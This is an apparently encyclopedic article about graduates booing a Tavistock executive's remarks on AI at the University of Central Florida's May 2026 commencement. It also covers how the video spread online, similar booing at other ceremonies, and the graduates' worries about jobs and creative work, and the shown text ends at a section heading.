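# The booing of Gloria Caulfield over AI at the University of Central Florida's May 2026 commencement

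## The ceremony, the speaker and the graduates

On the evening of Friday, 8 May 2026, Gloria Caulfield, an executive at the property developer Tavistock, gave the commencement address to arts, humanities and communication graduates at the University of Central Florida (UCF) in Orlando. Many of them booed when she said the rise of artificial intelligence (AI) was the next Industrial Revolution. Extracts from the speech spread online within days, and on 15 May graduates of the University of Arizona booed Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, at their commencement.

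### Six ceremonies in two days

A commencement is an American university's graduation ceremony, and the commencement address is a speech given there by an invited guest, who usually offers congratulations, career advice and remarks about the times. The printed program from UCF (2026) lists a procession, the national anthem, a welcome from the president and some words from a student leader before the guest speaker. The deans, the provost and the president confer the degrees afterwards, so the graduates were still waiting for theirs when Caulfield spoke. UCF allowed about two hours for the evening ceremony.

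UCF has more than 70,000 students. Only one other public university in the country enrolls more, according to Mediaite's *College Graduation Speaker Shocked When Students Loudly Boo Her*. UCF was once small enough for a single ceremony. Its first graduating class, in 1970, had 422 students, and the astronaut John Young was the speaker, according to a short history on SNAC, an online catalog of archival records. The university now divides its graduates by college (a group of related departments) and holds a series of ceremonies in its basketball arena. In its announcement of the spring 2026 ceremonies, UCF said it expected to award nearly 10,000 degrees over two days. The Orlando television station WESH, which Mediaite cited, reported more than 10,000 graduates.

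There were six ceremonies, each with its own speaker.

| Ceremony | Graduates | Speaker | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, 9 a.m. | Business; hospitality management | Barry Miller | President, Voloridge Investment Management |
| Friday, 2 p.m. | Health professions and sciences; medicine; nursing | Brian Adams | President and CEO, AdventHealth Central Florida Division |
| Friday, 7 p.m. | Arts and humanities; communication and media | Gloria Caulfield | Vice president of strategic alliances, Tavistock Development Company |
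| Saturday, 9 a.m. | Community innovation and education | Barbara Gellman-Danley | President, Higher Learning Commission |
| Saturday, 2 p.m. | Sciences, apart from communication and media | Maj. Gen. James Smith | Commander, Space Training and Readiness Command, US Space Force |
| Saturday, 7 p.m. | Engineering and computer science; graduate studies; optics and photonics | Peter Lee | President, Microsoft Science |

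Most of the speakers had backgrounds related to what their graduates had studied. Miller, who runs a hedge fund, earned a finance degree at UCF and had just given $50 million to its business college. A hospital executive addressed the nurses and doctors, and the head of a body that accredits colleges addressed the future teachers. Lee, a former head of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, spoke to the engineers. His official biography is the only one of the six that mentions AI. The match was weakest on Friday evening, when Caulfield, who works in property development and health, spoke to graduates who had mostly studied neither.

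### Caulfield, Tavistock and Lake Nona

Tavistock Development Company is building Lake Nona, a planned community in southeast Orlando designed around health. The Lake Nona Impact Forum says the community has a sports and performance center, miles of trails, dozens of parks and a cluster of medical and life-science organizations that includes Johnson & Johnson and the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Tavistock calls Lake Nona a "living lab", and according to its biography of Caulfield, she is in charge of health and medical partnerships there as well as business development. UCF similarly says in its biography that she manages corporate partnerships, works with national and global partners on health innovation, and leads strategy for Lake Nona.

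She is best known locally for the Lake Nona Impact Forum, an annual meeting on health innovation. UCF's biography calls her its "chief architect and creative force", and the local paper Nonahood News called her "the mastermind behind the forum". The forum also lists Rasesh Thakkar, senior managing director of the parent company, Tavistock Group, as a co-founder. According to the forum's *Previous Speakers* page, more than 700 chief executives, health innovators and other prominent guests attend each year, and past speakers include Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, former US president George W. Bush, former British prime minister David Cameron and the soprano Renée Fleming. Attendance is by invitation. Nonahood News remarked that the forum admits only a few locals and that little news had come out of its first twelve meetings.

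She is also president of the Lake Nona Institute. In 2023 she commented in that role on a competition for start-ups, saying she hoped their innovations would "enable a whole new living experience", according to the Lake Nona Impact Forum. Much of her job is to bring executives, investors and health companies together around new technology, and people in such jobs tend to speak warmly about innovation. Outside that job, she sits on the StartUp Health Impact Board, which works with health entrepreneurs, and on the advisory board of LFE Capital, which backs female founders and wellness companies.

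Before Tavistock she worked for AdventHealth, the hospital system whose regional head spoke to UCF's health graduates that same afternoon. Her last post there, according to UCF, was senior executive director for community development. The Org's *Gloria Caulfield*, a profile on a website that compiles company staff lists and is not always reliable, says she worked in marketing and community development at Florida Hospital, as AdventHealth's Orlando system was then known, from 1990 to 2008. It then lists three years as vice president of marketing at a firm named Paquin, followed by Tavistock from 2011. It describes her University of Arizona degree as business administration with a concentration in marketing. If the dates and titles are right, she had spent about twenty years in the field that the advertising and public relations graduates in her audience hoped to enter. UCF's biography omits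 her marketing career and presents her as a figure in health innovation.

UCF's announcement does not say why the university invited Caulfield. It introduces all six speakers together as people whose leadership spans "some of Central Florida's most influential industries", followed by their biographies. UCF's rules on related matters do not explain the choice either. The UCF Faculty Senate's *Commencements Convocations and Recognition Committee* advises on the number and kinds of ceremonies and reviews proposals for honorary degrees. UCF policy lets anyone in the university community nominate a person for an honorary degree, with the endorsement of a dean or division, but an honorary degree is separate from an invitation to speak. Some universities are more open about speaker invitations. The University of Florida's *Commencement Speaker Nomination* page, for example, invites members of that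 university to propose speakers for its main spring ceremony, and asks for people with a strong connection to the institution and a talent for delivering "a positive message".

Florida executives with ties to the university are familiar commencement speakers at UCF. UCF (2018) announced as a speaker Carolyn Roberts, who founded a real-estate firm in Ocala and had served on the board of the university's foundation. The speakers in Space Coast Daily's *UCF Holds Spring 2019 Commencement Ceremonies May 2-4* included William Yeargin, who ran the boat builder Correct Craft and sat on UCF's board of trustees, and Frank St. John, a business executive and UCF alumnus. In 2026, both Miller and Adams were also alumni.

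Caulfield is not a UCF alumna, but she oversees health and medical partnerships at Lake Nona, where the university has its College of Medicine. The forum's organizers also count UCF among the institutions in the community's health cluster. She would have had ordinary professional reasons to know UCF's leaders, which could plausibly explain the invitation. That is a guess, and it would not explain why UCF had her address the arts graduates rather than, say, the medical ones.

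### Who was graduating

The College of Arts and Humanities shared the 7 p.m. ceremony with the Nicholson School of Communication and Media. The Nicholson School belongs to the College of Sciences but graduated separately from the rest of it, according to the schedule in Addition Financial Arena's *UCF Spring Commencement*.

UCF published no headcount for the evening, but its program lists every candidate by degree. The College of Arts and Humanities has 794 names, 698 of them for bachelor's degrees. Counting the Nicholson School's students takes more judgment, because they are listed among all the others in the College of Sciences. Including communication, advertising and public relations, journalism, film, digital media, and media production as the school's fields adds 820 names, 794 of them for bachelor's degrees. The total is 1,614 listings. Some people appear twice because they were finishing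 two degrees, so the listings represent about 1,600 people, or roughly one in six of the graduates that weekend.

This hand count may be off by a few dozen. Attendance is less certain, because the program lists the students due to graduate, whether or not they attended. Each graduate could get up to five guest tickets, so guests may have outnumbered graduates several times over.

The same count shows what they had studied. These were the largest groups among the bachelor's candidates, with related degrees put together:

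| Field | Names in the program |
|---|---|
| Communication | 238 |
| Game design | 183 |
| English, including creative writing (83) | 171 |
| Film | 133 |
| Animation | 101 |
| Web, interactive and social media | 83 |
| Studio art | 76 |
| Advertising and public relations | 68 |
| Graphic design | 66 |

Media production, history, theatre, architecture and music came next, along with small groups in philosophy, religion and languages. Journalism, which Mediaite put first in its list of the graduates' fields, had only 31 names. The master's and doctoral candidates numbered about 120 and included novelists and poets in training, theatre students, filmmakers, historians and students of the design of theme-park attractions and similar "themed experiences".

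Many of the graduates had chosen fields that depend on software. Bachelor's degrees with "digital media" or "emerging media" in their titles, which cover the game designers, animators, graphic designers and web specialists, account for 433 of the names, well over a quarter of the bachelor's candidates in the arena that night. In announcing the ceremonies, UCF had named "digital and emerging media" among the "in-demand fields" for which it prepares students, along with engineering, computer science, business and nursing.

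Graduates in all these fields expect to earn a living by producing text, pictures, sound, video or interactive work. Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound, video or code from a user's description in ordinary language. Developers train these systems on very large collections of existing work, and the systems use statistical patterns in that work to generate new material.

Generative AI came into wide public use through ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI released in late November 2022. Students who graduated in May 2026 after the standard four years had started college about three months before its release. Others had transferred or taken longer, but for a large part of the class, generative AI arrived during their first semester and improved in every year of their studies.

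## What Caulfield said and how the crowd responded

Caulfield spoke for about 11 minutes. UCF streamed the ceremony and posted the video on YouTube, where her remarks begin about an hour and a quarter in, according to Mediaite. Knight News, a student news outlet at UCF, gave the fullest outline of the speech, and Mediaite transcribed the longest stretch of her exchange with the crowd. Many outlets quoted the same lines about AI with small variations, so the wording of those lines is fairly certain. Reporters mostly paraphrased the first half of the speech.

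### The first six minutes

Caulfield opened by thanking the university's staff for having her, according to the video-game site Kotaku (2026). She encouraged the graduates to "soak in this experience". Then she talked about people she had met through her work, calling them some of the "most prolific leaders and innovators of our time".

No single report lists everyone Caulfield named. Shibu (2026), in *She Praised AI in Her Graduation Speech*, an article for the business magazine Entrepreneur, mentions Jeff Bezos, FedEx founder Fred Smith and the former presidents George W. Bush and Bill Clinton. Chloe Greenberg of Orlando Weekly adds the skier Lindsey Vonn and the basketball player Magic Johnson. Only Houda Eletr, a graduate, mentions a seventh person, the former Starbucks chief executive Howard Schultz. She complained to Greenberg about having to listen to a speech on Schultz and Bezos,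 and she probably remembered correctly, since she was in the arena. Bezos and Bush had been guests at Caulfield's Lake Nona Impact Forum, so Caulfield was drawing at least partly on her own professional circle.

She wanted the graduates to see these people as former dreamers like themselves. In Shibu's summary, they had found their passions early, stayed committed to them and not let fear hold them back. Her main example was Bezos, whose story she told in depth, according to Knight News. He dreamed in high school of going to space and years later got there through Blue Origin, the rocket company he founded.

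Caulfield then spoke about the arts, in a passage that most of the coverage left out. According to Knight News, she praised theatre, music and art as medicine and cited research that they are critical to human health. This part of the speech was closest to what her audience had studied. She spoke from the perspective of her own field, health, and valued the arts for their benefits to patients and the public. The reports do not mention her discussing the arts as a way to earn a living.

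Accounts differ on how well this first part went. Knight News wrote that everything was "going smoothly" until she reached AI. The Star's *Graduates boo commencement speech about AI*, a reprint of a New York Times report, says she had already lost some of the crowd by praising Bezos and other wealthy business leaders. Both could be true, since those people may have disliked the speech quietly at first. Alexander Rose Tyson, an animation graduate, told the Times that the graduates "weren't, like, booing or anything from the start". Kotaku's writer thought the speech turned strange as soon as Bezos came up, but also wrote that the loud reaction began with the remark about AI.

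### The exchange over AI

Caulfield got to AI six minutes into the speech, according to Moneywise's *Florida graduation speaker booed for calling AI 'the next industrial revolution'*. She first talked about change in general, telling the graduates it was an understatement to say that "we are living in a time of profound change". She said change was "very exciting" and could also be "daunting", and her next sentence set off the booing.

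| Caulfield's line | The crowd | Her reaction |
|---|---|---|
| "The rise of artificial intelligence is the next Industrial Revolution." | Murmurs, then boos that grew louder; a shout of "AI sucks!" | Laughed, backed away from the lectern and turned to the officials on the platform: "What happened?" Then told the crowd she had "struck a chord" and asked whether she could finish her speech |
| "Only a few years ago, AI was not a factor in our lives." | Loud cheers and applause | Threw up her hands, laughed and turned to the platform again: "we've got a bipolar topic here, I see" |
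| "And now AI capabilities are in the palm of our hands." | More boos | "Oh, I love it. Passion, let's go" |

Reports quote the first line in almost the same form. Mediaite, Kotaku, Knight News and others begin it with "the rise of", but *What made UCF graduates boo a commencement speaker talking AI* (2026), from the local television station News 6, quotes her as saying only that "artificial intelligence is the next industrial revolution". News 6 had reviewed the full speech but most likely shortened the sentence, which hardly affects her meaning.

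According to 404 Media's *Students Boo Commencement Speaker After She Calls AI the 'Next Industrial Revolution'*, the crowd murmured first, Caulfield paused, and then the booing broke out. This fits Tyson's recollection that no one person started it and that it was "just sort of like a collective, 'This sucks.'" According to Mediaite, the noise was still rising while Caulfield had her back to the graduates.

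The booing was loud. The Miami Herald's *UCF graduates boo 'tone deaf' speaker who praised AI*, which reprints an Orlando Sentinel report, calls it "thunderous". 404 Media wrote of "thousands of booing graduates", but UCF's program listed only about 1,600 candidates for that ceremony, so that figure cannot be right. Guests may have joined in, though the reports attribute the booing to the graduates. Some graduates did not boo. One of them, Dillon Delaney, told the Sentinel that he understood why others did.

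Caulfield clearly had not expected this. Reporters described her reaction differently, depending on how much sympathy they had for her. The Times reported that she "stammered" and looked over her shoulder as if for "an escape hatch". The Blaze, a conservative outlet that disliked the speech for its own reasons, called her "paralyzed" in *Commencement speaker praises AI and globalism* (2026). Moneywise said she laughed as she turned to the school officials, and Mediaite described a nervous laugh and a moment of confusion. The reports agree more closely on what she did. She laughed, stepped back, turned around with her hands out and asked the people behind her what had happened. None of the reports mentions an answer from the platform.

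Accounts differ on exactly when someone shouted "AI sucks!" Mediaite places the shout while Caulfield was facing the platform, before she said she had struck a chord. 404 Media places it a few seconds later, after she asked whether she could finish. There may have been more than one shout. 404 Media's subheading says "students" yelled the words, but its article mentions only "someone", and Greenberg describes one person "grumbling" them. All these accounts place the shouting before the next line of the speech.

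Caulfield presumably wanted to show how fast AI had arrived when she said it had been absent from people's lives a few years earlier. The graduates applauded the line as if it were good news. Moneywise described the applause as being as loud as the first round of boos. In *Graduation Speaker Shocked When She's Loudly Booed by Students*, a report for the technology site Futurism, Dupré (2026) says the video showed students raising their hands in the air as they cheered.

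Two local broadcasters took the cheers as a sign that the mood was more mixed. Fox 35's *UCF graduates boo commencement speaker over AI remarks*, which drew on UCF's video, says that the reaction "later softened" at this point, and News 6 says Caulfield "acknowledged the divided reaction in the room". Caulfield seems to have seen it that way too. She apparently used "bipolar" to mean that the audience was split between two opposite views of AI, although the word is better known as the name of a psychiatric condition.

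Kotaku and Dupré both thought Caulfield had misread the crowd, and the order of events supports them. The graduates booed when she called AI a historic change, cheered when she reminded them of the time before it, and booed again when she said it was now in everyone's hands. Someone who disliked AI would have reacted this way to all three lines. The video doesn't show whether the same people reacted each time, and some graduates were more relaxed about AI than others, but the cheers are poor evidence of a pro-AI group in the crowd.

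Caulfield answered the second round of boos with the reply about passion. Writers punctuated it differently, and Dupré reversed its two halves, but the words are much the same in every version. By then she had stopped asking what was wrong and was treating the noise as enthusiasm. According to Mediaite, she was already returning to her prepared remarks as she said it.

### The rest of the speech

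Dupré says the viral clip is two minutes long. Caulfield had nearly five minutes left when the first boos began, and she used them to make the argument her opening line had introduced.

She started by comparing the rise of AI to the changes around the time of her own graduation, when, according to Shibu, the internet was emerging and cellphones were becoming smaller and more common. Greenberg's summary also mentions email, and The Blaze's mentions text messages. Caulfield asked the graduates for no "giggles", so she seems to have expected them to find it funny that anyone had ever worried about texting. "I know it sounds amusing," she said, but "we had no idea how any of these technologies would impact the world".

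She told the graduates that people had feared then, too, that technology would take their jobs. The Blaze quoted her as describing "some of the same trepidations and concerns we are now facing". But the new technology had turned out to be "a game-changer for global economic development", she said, and had brought a "proliferation of new businesses that never existed", naming Apple, Google and Meta. Whether or not this history supports her optimism about AI, she was addressing the graduates' main worry, which was work, and the short clip left most of that out.

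Speaking as "an optimist", Caulfield then said, in Shibu's transcription, that AI "alongside human intelligence" could help people "solve some of humanity's greatest problems". She added that many of the graduates would "play a role in making this happen".

The Times described this as a "more conciliatory tone" toward the end of the speech. It seems more likely that Caulfield had planned to say it than that she was softening her message because of the boos. Her promise that AI would work alongside people follows directly from her claim that earlier fears had proved mistaken, and Shibu quotes it as the conclusion of that argument. None of the quotations shows her withdrawing or qualifying anything in response to the crowd. Her improvised remarks were short and good-humored, and she did not ask the graduates what they objected to.

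According to Knight News, near the end of her speech she stressed the importance of communication, the largest single field of study in the arena. She finished by calling the present moment another industrial revolution, for the third time by the outlet's count. The Blaze says she used the comparison "several times", and most reports quote it once. Knight News's count is the better one because the outlet followed the speech to its end and gives a specific number. The coverage does not quote the second and third mentions.

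Reports also conflict on whether the graduates kept booing. Moneywise says Caulfield had to pause for boos "a few more times" while making her case. Its only example is the remark about passion, which Mediaite and Greenberg both link to the second round of boos, at the start of the AI passage. The Blaze, which quotes more of the later part than most outlets, says the crowd "remained subdued" for the rest of the speech. Knight News reports no further booing either, even at the last mention of an industrial revolution. Most likely, the crowd booed loudly twice, with the cheers in between, all within a minute or two, then quieted and let her finish. There may also have been scattered jeers that reporters thought too minor to mention.

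Greenberg estimated that Caulfield spent about three of her 11 minutes praising the future of AI, and Moneywise also put the argument that followed the boos at three minutes. AI first came up six minutes into the speech, which leaves about two minutes for the close.

A master's student complained to Knight News about "the whole speech praising AI", and the Sentinel summarized the address as being about how people are often skeptical of new technologies that end up succeeding. Caulfield spent more of the speech on successful people and the arts. But she talked for several minutes about people who did not let fear hold them back, then asked the graduates not to be afraid of AI, so a listener could reasonably have heard it all as one argument.

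It is unclear whether anyone at UCF read the speech beforehand. News 6 asked the university whether it reviews commencement speeches in advance, but News 6's report does not include an answer. In an Instagram post quoted by Kotaku, Caulfield called the event "an extraordinary evening" and said she was "humbled" to have spent it "igniting optimism and potential in our future leaders".

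## How the clip spread between 8 and 15 May

The recording of UCF's livestream stayed on YouTube, where anyone could watch the speech or copy parts of it. For about two days, the booing seems to have attracted little notice outside Orlando. Then short extracts spread widely on social media, and by Tuesday, 12 May, the story was on national television.

### The first posts

In *Florida University Students Boo Speaker Praising AI as the 'Next Industrial Revolution'*, published on the entertainment site The Nerd Stash on 11 May, Klinger-Meyers (2026) traced the clip to a TikTok user called Kennethudut. The article doesn't date the TikTok video, but it includes a copy that an account named LeisureTime TV posted on X on Sunday, 10 May, with a caption about "boomers" using AI to replace the graduates' jobs. If Kennethudut posted first, the TikTok video went up between 8 and 10 May.

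People were discussing the clip on Bluesky by Sunday night. Kotaku reproduced a post by the software engineer Cabel Sasser, and its time stamp converts to 10:11 p.m. that day in Orlando. Sasser found Caulfield's shock "instructive" because, in his view, people inside a bubble assume everyone else is in it too.

June Sternbach, whom Dupré identified as a member of the satirical newspaper The Onion, shared the clip on X on Monday, 11 May, and wrote that the tech world had "genuinely not grappled with how many people despise them and what they make". The Orlando Sentinel quoted the post and reported that it had more than 6 million views and 63,000 likes, the best-documented audience of any post sharing the clip. The Miami Herald reprinted the Sentinel's report at 8:23 p.m. on 13 May, so the post drew that audience in less than three days.

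Mediaite reported that several posts had millions of views each and that the vast majority of posts about the speech sided with the graduates. No report gives a count for the TikTok video or a total across platforms. According to Know Your Meme's *AI Graduation Speech Booing* (2026), a user-written entry that the site's editors had not yet confirmed, UCF's original recording had only 54,000 views after nearly a month. Sternbach's post alone had more than a hundred times as many, although X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, even if that person doesn't watch the video.

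### From local reports to national television

Several reports of the speech carry no date, and others survive only as reprints, which can make them look later than they were. The ABC News segment *UCF graduation speaker met with boos amid remarks on AI* (2026) has a firm date. So does the reprint of a column by Dave Lee of Bloomberg Opinion, The Royal Gazette's *AI the unwanted guest at graduation ceremonies* (2026). These are the most likely original dates:

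| Report | Original date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 404 Media | 11 May or earlier | Undated, but a stored copy exists from 11 May |
| Klinger-Meyers, The Nerd Stash | 11 May | Dated |
| Greenberg, Orlando Weekly | 12 May or earlier | Undated, but the sports site OutKick cited it on 12 May |
| Knight News | Unknown | Undated |
| News 6 | 12 May | Dated |
| ABC News | 12 May | Dated |
| Lee's column, in The Royal Gazette | 11 to 13 May | Refers to Monday, 11 May, in the past; reprinted early on 13 May |
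| Shibu, Entrepreneur | 13 May | Dated |
| Orlando Sentinel, in the Miami Herald | 13 May or shortly before | Reprinted on the evening of 13 May |
| New York Times, in The Star | 18 May or earlier | Reprinted on 18 May |

Mediaite's report probably belongs near the top of the table, since it says the ceremony took place "this weekend". It also quotes Greenberg, so Orlando Weekly published even earlier. The Times report doesn't mention Schmidt, so the newspaper may have published it, or at least finished reporting it, before the news from Arizona spread.

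Local reporters supplied most of what is known about the audience. Greenberg, Knight News, News 6 and the Sentinel quoted graduates, while Kotaku and Futurism worked from the video and other people's posts. CNN had shown the clip by 13 May. Dillon Delaney, the digital media graduate who had not booed, told the Sentinel that friends in his home state of Alabama had texted him after seeing it on CNN.

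### What the retelling changed

As Dupré described it, the clip ran from Caulfield's remarks about change to her reply about "passion", so it left out her praise of the arts and the later argument about jobs. On 14 May, Florida Trend's *Who said that?* (2026) ran an even shorter excerpt as Florida's quote of the day: "What happened? Okay, I struck a chord."

Most headlines left out her name and called her a speaker. The articles usually called her a real estate executive, which is accurate about her employer but gives little idea of her work on health partnerships. A later Moneywise article called her a "healthcare executive", which is arguably closer. Boing Boing's *Another graduation speaker hypes AI to boos* (2026) placed her in private equity, which her published biographies don't support. Sternbach's post treated her as a representative of the technology industry, though those biographies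 don't show that she ever worked in it. To people who saw the clip without context, she represented the companies that make AI.

The Blaze said in its headline that Caulfield had praised "globalism". It argued that her points mirrored the policies of the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting. But the closest phrase to "globalism" that it quotes from her is "global economic development", and none of its quotations from her mention the forum.

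Some accounts also overstated how much the booing disrupted the speech. Klinger-Meyers wrote that Caulfield rushed the rest of it, and Moneywise wrote that boos "drowned out" the speaker. The most serious error is in an OutKick article carried by Fox News, which says that she "got booed offstage", although she stayed and finished her speech. The OutKick writer, a UCF graduate, was sympathetic to Caulfield and thought she was "not wrong" about AI. He may have meant the phrase as a joke, since he compared the scene to a speaker throwing down her graduation cap and putting on a rival university's, but a reader who had not seen the video could easily take it literally.

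### No comment from Caulfield, Tavistock or UCF

News 6 left Caulfield a voicemail and had not heard back by the time it published. The Sentinel emailed Tavistock for her comments and got no reply, and the company did not answer the Times's requests either.

The Sentinel reported that UCF's media office did not respond to its inquiry, whereas Fox 35 reported that a spokesperson declined to comment. UCF also declined to comment to the business magazine Fast Company, whose report is preserved in Government Technology's *Graduating Students Boo AI at Commencement Ceremonies*. The university may have ignored the first inquiries and declined later ones. Either way, it did not explain the invitation or the speech, or defend its guest.

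The coverage quotes only one public statement by any of the three, Caulfield's Instagram post about the evening, and the quoted parts don't mention the boos. No later statement has turned up in reports from the rest of May or early June.

### Booing at other ceremonies

Graduates at Marquette University in Milwaukee also objected to their speaker that weekend. Chris Duffey, who leads work on AI at the software company Adobe, spoke there on Saturday, 9 May. The university had announced him months earlier, to heavy criticism on Instagram, and students had petitioned for someone else, according to The Vindicator's *Graduates boo pep talks on AI at college commencements*. Lee heard mild booing on the livestream as Duffey began to speak, though a Marquette official told Lee that the speech was not about AI. The same weekend, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, drew big cheers at Carnegie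 Mellon University when he told the audience that AI had started there.

The incident closest to UCF's took place that Saturday afternoon at Middle Tennessee State University (MTSU). Scott Borchetta, founder of the record company Big Machine, was addressing graduates, many of whom had studied in the media college that MTSU had renamed after him. He told them that streaming and social media had already remade the music business and that "AI is rewriting production as we sit here". When some booed, he answered, "Deal with it. Like I said, it's a tool." He then challenged them to do something about it, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *CEO defends AI after graduates boo commencement speech* (2026).

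Borchetta's crowd was probably quieter than Caulfield's. Stereogum described scattered boos that grew after his retort, and Gizmodo's *The Booing Will Continue Until Commencement Speeches Improve* (2026) found the noise "barely audible" in the video. The university's own account, MTSU News' *MTSU spring '26 grads urged to 'give something back … embrace opportunities'* (2026), quotes Borchetta on AI at some length but doesn't mention the booing. Unlike UCF, MTSU answered reporters, telling Fast Company that it was "compassionate" about students' worries about AI and their careers and defending its speaker's message. Stereogum dates the speech to 10 May, but MTSU's account confirms it was 9 May.

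Two more incidents followed on Friday, 15 May, both in Arizona. At Glendale Community College, near Phoenix, an AI system reading out graduates' names as they crossed the stage began to announce the wrong ones or none at all. The Arizona Daily Star (2026) reported that it mixed up or skipped hundreds of names. Phoenix New Times gave a lower figure, reporting that dozens went unread. The crowd booed when the college's president, Tiffany Hernandez, explained that "we're using a new AI system as our reader", and again when she said that the affected graduates could not walk a second time. A few minutes later she reversed that decision, and a person read the names.

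Eric Schmidt spoke the same day, 15 May, to about 10,000 graduates at the University of Arizona. They booed him repeatedly as he described how AI would touch every profession and every relationship. "I can hear you," he told them, and he acknowledged a fear in their generation that "the machines are coming, that the jobs are evaporating". *College students are booing commencement speakers celebrating AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) wrongly dates the speech to Sunday, and The Vindicator wrongly places it "over the weekend". NPR's *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026) gives the correct date, which matches the Friday that Lee had announced in advance.

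AI was only one of the crowd's grievances against Schmidt. He also faced a petition over allegations that he denies, and some of the audience booed before he had mentioned AI. University Herald's *University of Arizona Students Boo Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (2026) reported student protests over his record. Olivia Malone, a graduate, told The Vindicator that people near her had shouted "Epstein files!" Schmidt's name appears in records about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which, as the newspaper noted, does not imply wrongdoing. The crowd's reaction in Arizona is therefore harder to interpret than the one at UCF, where the loud booing began with a single sentence about AI.

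### Did the UCF clip influence the later crowds?

The clip almost certainly did not prompt the booing at MTSU. Borchetta spoke less than a day after Caulfield, and the earliest dated copy of her clip is from the day after his speech. A few MTSU graduates could have seen an early TikTok post or heard from a friend in Orlando, but nobody has reported that any did. The timing was the same at Marquette, where opposition to Duffey was also months old. Graduates at Glendale had just watched a machine spoil their moment on stage, which gave them reason enough to boo it without an example from Florida.

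The University of Arizona is the only place where the clip could plausibly have influenced the crowd. By 15 May it had circulated for at least five days, drawn millions of views on X and been covered on national television, so many of the graduates had probably come across it. Lee's column had already named Schmidt among the technology leaders who would soon face graduates. Seeing one crowd boo a speaker without apparent consequences could make another crowd more willing to do the same.

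But the coverage contains no direct evidence that this happened, such as graduates saying that the clip had encouraged them or messages from before the ceremony that mentioned UCF. Malone gave her own reasons. She said that the university discouraged students from using AI and penalized them for it, then chose a champion of AI to address them, and that the speech felt like an advertisement for Gemini, Google's AI model. The petition shows that some students also objected to Schmidt on other grounds.

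Know Your Meme suggests a causal link. It says that anti-AI sentiment, "coupled with virality and increased media attention", was followed by similar incidents elsewhere. But the first incident it lists, Borchetta's, happened before the clip went viral. It seems more likely that graduates at several universities shared the same worries and reacted the same way when a speaker brought up AI, though the clip may have encouraged them somewhat by the time Schmidt spoke.

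The clip more clearly affected what the public noticed. According to Gizmodo, the video of Borchetta surfaced only after Schmidt's speech, when people online looked for earlier examples. On 22 May, Boing Boing mocked Borchetta for not having "got the memo" from the booing of Caulfield and Schmidt, though he had spoken six days before Schmidt. Later coverage generally treated UCF as the start of a trend. In *Scaring college kids about AI coming for their jobs*, published in the New York Post in June, Schlott (2026) wrote that it had "apparently started" with Caulfield.

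## Why graduates objected

The graduates who spoke to reporters mostly objected to Caulfield's enthusiasm about AI or to her discussing it at an arts graduation. A listener could have made either objection and still believed her comparison of AI to the Industrial Revolution. Only one of the graduates clearly rejected the comparison.

### Who spoke to reporters

At least ten graduates gave reporters their views by name, out of a class of about 1,600.

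| Graduate | Field | Booed? | Quoted in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethan Lubin | Media production and management | Yes | New York Times, in The Star |
| Max Pascual | Fine arts | Not reported | New York Times, in The Star |
| Alexander Rose Tyson | Animation and visualization | Not reported | New York Times, in The Star |
| Modar Kajo | Film | Not reported | New York Times, in The Star |
| Don Strouble | Going into journalism | Not reported | Knight News |
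| Jason Gansham | Not reported | Not reported | Knight News |
| Braondon Cominksy | Master's degree, subject not reported | Not reported | Knight News |
| Houda Eletr | Communication and media | Yes | Orlando Weekly, by Greenberg |
| Dillon Delaney | Digital media | No | Orlando Sentinel, in Miami Herald |
| Madison Fuentes | English, creative writing | Not reported | News 6 |

Tyson said "we" when describing the booing, which suggests but doesn't prove that Tyson joined in. The names taken from Knight News may be misspelled, since the outlet also misspelled Caulfield's.

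Reporters chose whom to quote, and they were more likely to quote a graduate with a strong complaint than one who barely noticed the speech. Orlando Weekly quoted only Eletr, a former intern who still writes for the paper, as Greenberg disclosed at the end of the article. The graduates also gave their reasons afterwards, some when the clip was already famous. Tyson's memory of a collective "This sucks" suggests that many people booed before they had put a reason into words.

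### Fear of losing work

Graduates most often objected that employers use generative AI in place of people, especially those starting their careers. Lubin, who was looking for a job as a video editor, told the Times that many graduates were worried about companies using it "to replace artists rather than work alongside them". Later in the speech, Caulfield promised almost exactly what Lubin wanted, AI "alongside human intelligence", but they differed over whether companies were using it that way.

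Speaking for himself and the other new journalists, Strouble told Knight News that "our career path is compromised by AI". He said the same was true for arts and humanities graduates. Gansham called Caulfield tone deaf because her audience was about to look for entry-level work, which Gansham believed AI was eliminating.

The argument is strongest for people who have just graduated. An established editor can show an employer years of finished work, while a beginner usually builds a record by doing simpler jobs. If companies give those jobs to AI, beginners lose both the pay and the practice that would have prepared them for harder work. However, none of the graduates described losing a particular job or offer this way, and hiring data are a better test of the claim than their impressions.

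Fuentes addressed a common reply to such complaints, that young people need to accept AI. She told News 6 that the problem was not accepting AI, "because we know that AI exists", but that it was "taking away job opportunities from us". She was disputing Caulfield's welcome for AI, and her objection could hold even if the Industrial Revolution comparison is accurate.

A graduate could boo because the comparison seemed true. Someone who believes AI will change work as much as factories and steam power did has more reason to worry about finding a first job than someone who thinks AI is a fad. Caulfield called the change exciting, but a bigger change is worse news for a person who expects to lose by it.

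### The value of making art

Pascual wrote to the Times that people who push generative AI don't understand that artists find the labor of making art fulfilling. Pascual said that making something involves many "intricate and deliberate decisions", often based on the artist's own life, whereas an AI model "has not lived or experienced anything".

There are two independent arguments here. The first is that if someone enjoys drawing, a machine that does the drawing takes away the part they wanted to do, however good the picture is. Saving labor, the usual case for new machinery, doesn't benefit people who value the labor itself. The second argument is about the finished work, which Pascual thought was better for having a person's experience behind it.

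Lubin made a related point, saying that talking about AI at a college of arts and humanities "kind of goes against the humanities part". Both graduates were objecting to the idea that an economy transformed by AI would be better for people like them, though neither was denying that AI could transform it.

Pascual's argument about the artist is hard to dispute because it rests on what Pascual enjoys. It is limited as an argument against AI, since people can still draw by hand for pleasure whatever companies do. But these graduates wanted to be paid for work they found fulfilling, and employers pay mainly for the result. A client who is satisfied with a generated illustration won't hire an illustrator just because the illustrator enjoys the work. The objection is therefore much more serious if the graduates' fears about jobs are correct.

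The argument about the finished work is weaker as a prediction about jobs. Audiences may care whether a novel or film draws on somebody's life, but much paid creative work is for things like product videos and social media posts, where they may care much less.

### The speaker and the occasion

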